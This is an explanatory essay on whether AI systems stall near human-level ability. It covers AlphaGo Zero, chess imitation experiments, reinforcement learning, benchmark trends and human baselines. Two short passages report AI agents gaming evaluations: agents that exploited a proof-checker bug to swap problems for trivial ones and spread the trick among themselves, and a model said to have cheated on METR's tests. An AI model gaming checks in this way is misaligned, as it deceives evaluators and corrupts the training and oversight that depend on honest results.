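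Older assessments of robots fit the pattern. AI Impacts placed them at the "fumbling and slow" end of the human range on some manual tasks. It also cites robotics researcher Aaron Dollar's estimate that grasping had moved less than 1% of the way to the human level in 20 years. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rates AI as consistently superhuman at poker but below people in dexterity, except on specific tasks. These judgements are several years old, so they are weak evidence about robots in 2026.

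Other developments fit the paradox less well. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, and language models can hold a conversation, which almost every adult finds easy but programmers failed for decades to automate. Image classification was late to reach the human range but crossed it faster than any of the games. So the paradox may help to predict which abilities machines will acquire first, but not how quickly they will improve afterwards.

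The paradox may also owe some of its appeal to memorable examples. Chess is hard for people and was easy for machines, while folding laundry is the reverse. Nobody is surprised that people and machines can both tell whether a light is on, or that both struggle to predict share prices. Unless we count these cases too, we can't tell whether tasks that are hard for people are usually easier or harder for machines.

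Progress in robotics may instead be slow because of a lack of data. Developers could collect billions of pages of text from the internet, but there was no similar record of what hands feel and do. If this is the main obstacle, robots should improve quickly as companies record more physical work. But data alone may not be enough if robots are behind because evolution spent so long refining animal movement. Either way, clumsy robots wouldn't necessarily delay AGI, because the DeepMind group's definition covers only cognitive tasks.

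### Which tasks got onto the list

Most of the tasks with known crossing times are games. They have exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise by playing itself millions of times. Managing a hospital has none of these advantages, because its results take years to appear, people disagree about what counts as success, and nobody can run the same year twice. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its examples are board games and that the pattern may be less common elsewhere.

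Crossing times are also a biased sample, because a task has one only if machines completed the crossing. If programs had passed the best people on ten tasks and got stuck halfway through the human range on another ten, a list of crossing times would include only the first ten. The list therefore shows that machines don't always stop at the human level, but we can't use it to estimate how often they do.

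A machine that passes the human range on a test may still do less well in practice. MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* reports that people outperformed object-recognition models in real use, although the models did well on standard tests, including some designed to be difficult. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a Thai trial in which a program could match retina specialists but rejected between 8% and 39% of the images because their quality was too low. Poor lighting and unreliable internet connections also disrupted the screening.

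## Experiments on whether human training data limits a model

Chess and Go programs could practise against themselves, and the rules determined who had won. Language models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote, so they may not pass the human level in the same way. According to the human-data hypothesis, a system trained on human work cannot rise much above the people who produced it. If this is true, training data, rather than physics or hardware, sets a ceiling near the human level.

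A program that perfectly predicted an average chess player's moves would also make an average player's mistakes. Its training rewards it for matching the player, so finding a better move would not improve its score.

### Learning Go from people or from scratch

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) allows an unusually direct comparison, because its designers trained the same kind of neural network in two ways. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained one network to predict the moves in records of amateur games. The other started with random moves and learned only from games against itself, in a repeating cycle:

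1. The network suggests promising moves in a position and estimates who is winning.
2. A search uses these suggestions to explore the position 1,600 times, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays the game to the end, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions are closer to the search's choices and its estimates are closer to the actual results.
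5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

Nobody has to show the network better moves, because it usually plays better with search than alone. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

After three days of training, the network that learned from people chose the same move as a professional 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught program became the stronger player within the first 24 hours. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who would win professional games, but in their own figures its error was higher, at 0.207 compared with 0.177 for the self-taught network.

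So AlphaGo Zero played Go better than the other program, even though it was worse at imitating people. It rediscovered many corner sequences that professionals use, then came to play previously unknown variations more often. It also learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, a simple kind of chase that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

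The comparison doesn't show how strong a network that imitates human play could become. The human-trained network learned from amateur games, and professional games might have made it stronger. It also had a fixed collection of games, while the self-taught program kept generating new ones.

AlphaGo Master, an earlier program, first learned from human games and then improved through self-play. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human examples didn't keep it at the human level. AlphaGo Zero later beat it easily, but Master's human training games may not explain the difference, because Master also used features of the game that people had chosen by hand.

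Demis Hassabis and David Silver wrote that AlphaGo Zero's method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", as Scientific American reported. That is true of Go, but most work lacks Go's exact rules, so it matters whether a model can surpass people just by imitating them.

### Averaging out mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this by training small networks, built like language models, on chess games from the website Lichess. One network learned only from games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500. Each game was given as a string of characters, and the networks learned to predict the next character without being given the rules or shown a board.

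Each network then played 300 games against a chess engine set to three levels. The networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500, well above anyone they had learned from. The third network didn't surpass the best players in its training data.

The first two surpassed their players only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely output:

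new probability of a move ∝ (original probability)^(1 / temperature)

Suppose 40% of players find the good move in a certain position, and the other 60% are divided equally among six different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the network copies these frequencies and plays the good move 40% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales them all to add up to 100%, which raises the good move's share to 73%. At a temperature close to zero, the network plays the good move almost every time.

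A low temperature therefore works like a majority vote among the players. Weak players make different mistakes, so their votes for bad moves are split and the good move wins. Zhang and colleagues prove that without a low temperature, a perfect imitator of a group can't do better than the group's best member if every member is equally likely to have supplied each example, because the imitator's average result is the average of the members' results.

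Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the network's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the way weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder.

Voting helps only if people make different mistakes. If 60% of players make the same mistake, a low temperature makes the network make it every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect shared mistakes are why the third network failed to improve on its players. In the positions they could measure, moves varied less in the games with the higher rating limit. A player rated 1,000 may play like a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but a 1,500 player differs from a 2,000 player by more than carelessness. However, all three networks were small and played without seeing a board,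 so they may have been unable to play much above 1,500.

Voting also cannot find a move that no player considers. If one player in 10,000 sees a brilliant sacrifice, a low temperature makes the network even less likely to play it. Zhang and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond the reach of human experts. The experiment refutes the simplest version of the human-data hypothesis, that a model can never beat its best teacher, but the improvement comes from removing errors.

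### Combining what different people know

A model can also surpass each of its teachers by learning different things from different people. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts who wrote about the people and places of an invented world, so the models couldn't already know the answers.

In the first experiment, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, again because it favoured the most common answer.

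In the second experiment, the experts had specialities. Some versions gave each expert only 1% of the facts, and with enough experts the model still got nearly everything right. This works only if people write more about what they know. With two experts, the model can beat both only if the better expert on a topic also tends to write more about it. Lawyers probably write more about law than other people do, but on a subject like dieting, confident amateurs may outnumber the specialists.

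The third experiment used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who wrote a novel and another where that writer was born, and the model had to name the author's birthplace. It answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. Varying the wording of the training text raised the model's score to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate step, here the author's name, it got more than 60% right.

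These results help explain how a chatbot can know more than any one person. They are weaker evidence that it could become superintelligent by the DeepMind group's definition, because a large group of coordinated experts can also vote, send questions to the right specialist and combine its members' knowledge. A model may do all this faster and more cheaply, but to outperform the group however long the group takes, it needs something the experts can't supply. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

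### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Training a model to predict text produces a "base model". Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. A program can check the work by comparing final answers with known ones in mathematics or by running tests in coding, so the model doesn't need a person's solution to copy. AlphaGo Master learned in a similar way, so many researchers hoped reinforcement learning would take language models beyond human examples too.

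Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it had not yet done so. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then:

probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test with only two problems, the base model solves the easier one on 30% of attempts and the harder one on 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate on the easier problem to 90% but lowers the rate on the harder one to zero.

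| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problem, one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Harder problem, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average with one attempt | 16% | 45% |
| Average with 256 attempts | Over 99% | 50% |

The trained model does almost three times as well on a single attempt, but there is a problem it can no longer solve at all.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared open base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further with reinforcement learning, using six sets of mathematics problems. The trained versions did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them on every set when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. They report similar results for coding and for questions about images.

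A model that makes hundreds of attempts might get some answers right by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the hardest questions that the models had solved in a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had found the right answer to 25 of these questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning.

Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Training on a stronger model's answers, however, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. If this holds generally, reinforcement learning won't remove a limit that human data imposes on the base model.

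That conclusion depends on what counts as something a model can already do. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually solve every problem, given enough attempts. AlphaGo Zero also began with random moves, so its training clearly taught it something, even though every game it later played was possible from the start, if extremely unlikely. The base models differ because they found correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts. But a person who has 1,024 answers and no way to check them can't tell which is right, so improving the first attempt can matter a great deal in practice.

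Other researchers dispute the finding itself. *ProRL* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities if training continues long enough. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for curriculum training, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones.

The order in which a model trains on problems probably matters. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts and training allows it 16 attempts, it has about a one in 60,000 chance of ever earning a reward. Practice on easier problems could raise its success rate until it can learn from the hard one. AlphaGo Zero's training got harder automatically as it improved, because its opponent was always about as strong as it was.

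The amount of training may matter too. One of the coding models Yue and colleagues examined was trained on only 12,000 problems. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often use reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to require as much computing as text prediction, or more. The 2025 results are good evidence about short training of fairly small models, but much weaker evidence about the leading models of 2026.

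### Training on a model's own output

Developers' demand for text is growing faster than people can write it. Models could produce more, but Genewein and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues as evidence that repeatedly training a model on its own output can stop its progress or even make it worse, a failure known as model collapse.

A simple example shows how training on model-written text can reduce variety. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of human text, and each new model learns only from 1,000 words written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that the word never appears in the first sample. If it is missing, a model that only copies word frequencies will never use it, so no later model can learn it. Rare words and unusual ideas disappear first, and the text becomes more uniform with each generation.

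Developers can avoid this failure by keeping the human text and adding the generated text to it, so that the rare word stays in the training data. They can also select what the next model learns from, for example by using a reliable program to discard incorrect solutions. A model that solves 1% of the problems it attempts will still produce about 1,000 correct solutions in 100,000 attempts.

AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from its own games and kept improving, because its search improved its moves and the rules of Go determined who won. Genewein and colleagues think something similar could work for language models if developers let a model use more computation on each answer, then trained the next version to give the better answers directly. The researchers think the shortage of human text may slow progress without stopping it.

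This depends on how good the checking is. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly to other agents, although some objected and tried to alert the organisers. A model trained on these "proofs" would have become better at cheating.

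The human-data hypothesis is therefore least convincing in mathematics, coding and games, where a program can check whether an answer is good even if no person has given it. It is more plausible for work such as writing history, where the main test of quality is human judgement.

### Can a model form new concepts?

Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind group, proposes a deeper limit called the abstraction barrier. Models learn from human writing, in which people have already turned their experience of the world into concepts such as force and cause. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover fundamentally new concepts, because this requires an agent that experiences the world and connects it to symbols. If he is right, a model could combine existing ideas with superhuman speed and memory but never come up with a fundamentally new concept.

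If he is right, rapid progress up to the human level is weak evidence about progress beyond it. Models may be improving quickly on tests because the tests cover what people already know. Genewein and colleagues treat the barrier's existence as an open question, and they think large groups of systems might surpass people even if it exists.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment about a model trained on as much text as today's models, where the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Isaac Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

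A model trained only on text from before 1650 probably wouldn't arrive at quantum mechanics, but a brilliant scholar of that time with every book in Europe wouldn't have got there by thinking alone either. It took thousands of people more than two centuries of work on new instruments, experiments and mathematics. The thought experiment shows that science needs observations, which a model can get if someone connects it to a laboratory. It doesn't show that a model would be worse than a person at forming concepts from the same observations.

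AlphaGo Zero is a partial counterexample. Nobody taught it the concepts of influence and territory, yet it learned to play as though it understood both. Lerchner could reply that the program received the board as a grid of black and white stones, so Go had already been reduced to symbols. Finding useful patterns on a board is easier than working out how to divide the world into parts from raw sights and sounds. Recent AI proofs of open mathematical problems have the same weakness as evidence, because a new proof can rely entirely on existing concepts.

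### Models that know only the past

Researchers have begun to train models on historical text, which makes a version of the thought experiment possible. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small model trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. Training it would have cost about $1,440 at commercial prices. The model writes less fluently and coherently than real authors of the period, and the researchers leave open whether such models can ever reason as well as those trained on the modern web.

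Later projects are larger or more systematic. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how faithfully models represent the past, and includes Talkie-1930, a historical model with 13 billion parameters. *SciTBERT* (2026) presents a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025, each trained only on papers, patents and web text that existed by that year. These models learn to fill in missing words, so they couldn't write a new theory. But someone could check whether the 2015 model assigns a higher probability to a later discovery than to ideas that failed.

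If a model with a 1913 cutoff produced general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, it might have learned the theory from a modern preface that slipped into its training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to look for such leaks, using questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If the model correctly answers questions about events after its cutoff, its training data probably contains later information.

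Failure would also be hard to interpret, because historical models are still weak. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic*, the version of Talkie-1930 trained to follow instructions scored 22.6, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. A model that struggles with the established facts of its own period would be unlikely to discover relativity whether or not an abstraction barrier exists. To test for the barrier, researchers would need a historical model that could already do the physics of 1913 about as well as the physicists of the time, and would need to give it the experimental results those physicists had.

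## Trends in general-purpose AI measured against people

If human writing keeps models near the human level, general-purpose systems should improve more slowly as they approach that level. The main series of test results show no such slowdown. They are weaker evidence about what happens above the human level, because some tests have no human baseline and others stopped being informative soon after systems reached the human baseline.

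### The main series

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. The method treats a model's score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of its capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch can compare models from different years even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, because each shares some benchmarks with models released in between. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

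In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the record score on the index has since risen steadily by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without this ability. One of the first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored 137, so at that rate the record would reach about 165 two years later. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Progress on the index has therefore not slowed, but the index does not show where the human level is.

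METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them in units of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. It comes from fitting a curve to the results:

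probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. METR then corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. With the full 20% reduction, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would be 256 minutes, which still implies a doubling about every four months. This series has no human level either, because a skilled person can spend months on a single task, so there is no task length at which a model matches people.

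François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, which measure how well a system works out unfamiliar rules, have a human level for comparison. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, launched ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, in 2025. By then, at least two people had solved each puzzle, but the average participant solved only about 60% of them. GPT-6 Astra now scores 95% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 90%, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. Both scores are far above the average participant's and close to what a group of people can do together.

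ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in an unfamiliar game without instructions. People can solve every game. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% from the same day. The two Astra scores differ because each used a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the lower score comes from a standard harness used for every company's models, while the higher one comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

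The standard harness is better for comparing models, but the higher score matters at least as much for judging where progress stops, because a developer can choose what software to build around a model. Astra was apparently held back at 62.7% in large part by how it kept track of what it had already seen, which software could largely fix.

FrontierMath Tier 4, another Epoch test, contains research-level mathematics problems with final answers that a program can check. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, reproduces OpenAI's table, in which Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and Opus 5 scored 73.2%. There is no score for a typical adult, who would probably get nothing right. Few mathematicians could solve many problems outside their own field.

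| Series | Human level | Recent result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | None | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| METR 50% time horizon | None | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 60% for the average participant, 100% for a group | 95% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Not measured | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

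### When a test runs out

As with image classification, benchmark scores understate progress as they near their maximum, and Epoch's S-shaped curve shows by how much. Suppose s is 0.1 and a model scores 50% on a benchmark. If its successor gains 20 points of capability, the score rises to 88%. Another 20-point gain raises it only to 98%.

METR's tests no longer have enough long tasks to measure the longest horizons reliably. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of "at least 16 hours" (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours). METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. Five tasks are too few to distinguish with confidence between a model that never fails and one that succeeds on 55% of such tasks, which would still solve all five about one time in 20.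 In February 2026, METR had already described the suite as nearly saturated. In June it could give no robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated.

Errors in the answer key can also create a false ceiling, as they can in the tests for diabetic eye disease. Epoch's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

In November 2026 METR released results that include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Some of them are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So the earlier 16-hour limit came from the test rather than from a stall in the models' progress.

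### Whether progress is speeding up or slowing down

Even a test on which AI can still score much higher can mislead about the pace of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can establish whether AI is "hitting the wall" without a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for warming. AI has no such scale. Roughly the same models form a straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential curve on METR's chart. The index rises 14 points a year while METR's time horizon doubles three times, so each doubling corresponds to a gain of about five points, and the data give no reason to consider either shape more accurate.

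In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's scores for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but it rises steadily after that. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

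GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, a doubling every five or six months. Over the next nine months, on the harder stretch, horizons grew faster instead of slowing down as they might have if the early growth had been lucky. If Fithian is right, METR's chart understates how much progress has sped up.

METR also studied internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the company's own index of benchmarks. METR warned that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards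 Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the speed-up is clear only when unreleased models are counted. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so the public has to take much of the conclusion on trust.

The size of any acceleration is therefore quite uncertain. A stall would be easier to recognise, because new models would stop beating old ones whichever scale was used. That hasn't happened in any of these series.

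### Which people, under which conditions

Claiming that an AI system has surpassed people requires a sound measurement of how well people perform. In *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines, which are measurements of people's performance on the tests given to AI systems. They concluded that many lacked the rigour or documentation needed for a meaningful comparison. For example, the human score for image classification that machines passed in 2015 came from one person.

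METR's human baselines may make AI look less capable than it is, although poor baselines might be expected to do the reverse, since bored or badly paid volunteers don't do their best. METR sets the length of a task as the average time of the people who succeeded, ignoring those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the time horizons with the failed attempts included. They rose by 28% to 47%, because many tasks had been harder for people than the listed times implied.

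The same analysis found that the horizons depend heavily on who was timed. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 16 hours might really be 7 hours or 37. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation, because a mistake that makes every task look 30% shorter lowers the horizons of old and new models alike. A mistake that grows with the length of the task could affect the doubling time more. If METR's strongest people worked on its hardest tasks, the listed times for long tasks are too short for an average expert, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

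How well AI compares with professionals depends partly on how much of the job a test includes. In autumn 2025, two studies got very different results. For GDPval, OpenAI had experts compare work by models with work by professionals without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to human level, the point where graders prefer the model's work as often as the person's. A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, in which AI systems attempted freelance projects such as designing a product or developing a game. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that the best system did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

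Both figures are too old to describe the models of late 2026, but the difference between them is still informative because they came from models of about the same period. GDPval's tasks came with a clear brief and all the necessary documents, and Transformer notes that models did less well in occupations where people have to work out what a client wants. So a system can be at the human level on a profession's typical tasks while still being far below it in the profession as a whole.

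### Problems that nobody had solved

A test with an answer key contains only questions that someone has already answered, so even a perfect score on FrontierMath can't show that a model has gone beyond what people collectively know. Researchers need open problems to test for that.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems. Epoch AI assembled a set of 68 that mathematicians had not solved, and AI solved two of them, or 3%, in a run with a fixed budget. However, some of Erdős's problems have received little attention, so an open one is not necessarily hard. A specialist who spent a month on it might have solved it.

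OpenAI has made much larger claims. In October 2026, it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so they are much weaker evidence until mathematicians have read them. Even with a Lean proof, a person must check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant by the original problem, because the computer confirms only that the conclusion follows.

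Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the 722 manuscripts how many problems the model tried and failed to solve, a weakness the Erdős set doesn't have. The number of manuscripts is also a poor measure of importance, since one deep theorem may matter more than hundreds of minor ones.

Genewein and colleagues mention several other results, which are at different stages of checking. One is a proof by OpenAI's model that a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing liquids and gases, can become infinite in a finite time. Another is a proof, with a version in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about how much faster quantum computers can be. They also list "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held assumption that certain puzzles take exponentially long to solve. If one of these holds up, some problems that now look intractable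 would be less hard for both people and machines. In physics, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open theoretical problems.

The results with machine-checked proofs are the best available evidence against the simple view that a model trained on human work can't go beyond it. Averaging out people's mistakes, which explained how the chess networks surpassed the players they learned from, can't produce a proof that nobody had written. Combining known methods in a new way might, and human mathematicians solve most problems that way too. The results show that a model got to some answers first, not that it is better than the best mathematicians. They also come from the field where checking is easiest, so they are weak evidence about fields where people disagree over what counts as a good answer.

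### A ceiling in forecasting and persuasion

Most claims that AI progress will stop near the human level are too vague to test. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more precise one in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

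They expected this because they thought trained people already come close to the best possible performance at such tasks. For elections, this would be the same kind of limit that chaos places on weather forecasts.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that the AI systems they tested were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

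This doesn't strictly refute the prediction. A donation costs the donor money, but most people who give to charity wouldn't say they had acted against their own interests. An experiment that tried to talk people into harming themselves would be unethical, so researchers may never test the prediction directly. The result is stronger evidence against the reasoning behind the prediction, because no system could have raised nearly three times as much as professional canvassers if they had been close to the best possible performance. Since ordinary persuasion had so much room for improvement, it would be surprising if persuading people to act against their own interests had none. The study is a preprint, though, and other researchers will need to repeat it.

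The forecasting prediction has held up better, though the evidence is older. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants. It beat many experienced forecasters, but some people still did better. The prediction was also about teams of trained people, which usually forecast better than their members do alone. One tournament is a small sample, and models have improved a great deal since then, so the result can't settle whether a ceiling exists. A machine that beat the best human teams year after year would refute the prediction. If machines instead matched those teams but got no better at forecasting while they improved at everything else, that would be good evidence that the unpredictability of events sets a ceiling.

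### Long and open-ended work

The best evidence for a limit near or below the human level comes from tasks whose results can't be checked quickly. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment and are relevant to AI research. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by such shortfalls on open-ended tasks.

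Kirgis and colleagues (2026) went further in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by asking for a whole piece of research. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. Still, the agents managed the engineering, which METR's older tasks measure, but failed at the rest of the research, which those tasks mostly leave out.

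Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's employees do. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In July, Epoch had also introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. The first results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Even a capable employee would have trouble meeting the standard if she never learned from earlier assignments.

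Low reliability is a further problem. METR's headline figure is the length of task at which a model fails half the time, a failure rate few employers would accept. If β in METR's formula is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 4-hour tasks and 94% of the time on 1-hour tasks. It succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* gives a more recent figure. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts. Its average on a single attempt could be from 62.5%, if it always got the other questions wrong, to about 91%, if it was equally reliable on every question.

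Companies' records of their own work show how quickly this is changing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. So unless the mix of tasks changed, the length of task they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in about seven months. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

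Ramez Naam, a technology writer, considers such records much better evidence than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real workplaces. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than people had predicted from the chart. He is right that the chart overstates what agents can do at work now, since agents that fail on more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks are far from a 16-hour horizon on that work. But OpenAI's figures are still rising, so they are evidence that workplace performance lags behind test performance rather than that it has stopped improving.

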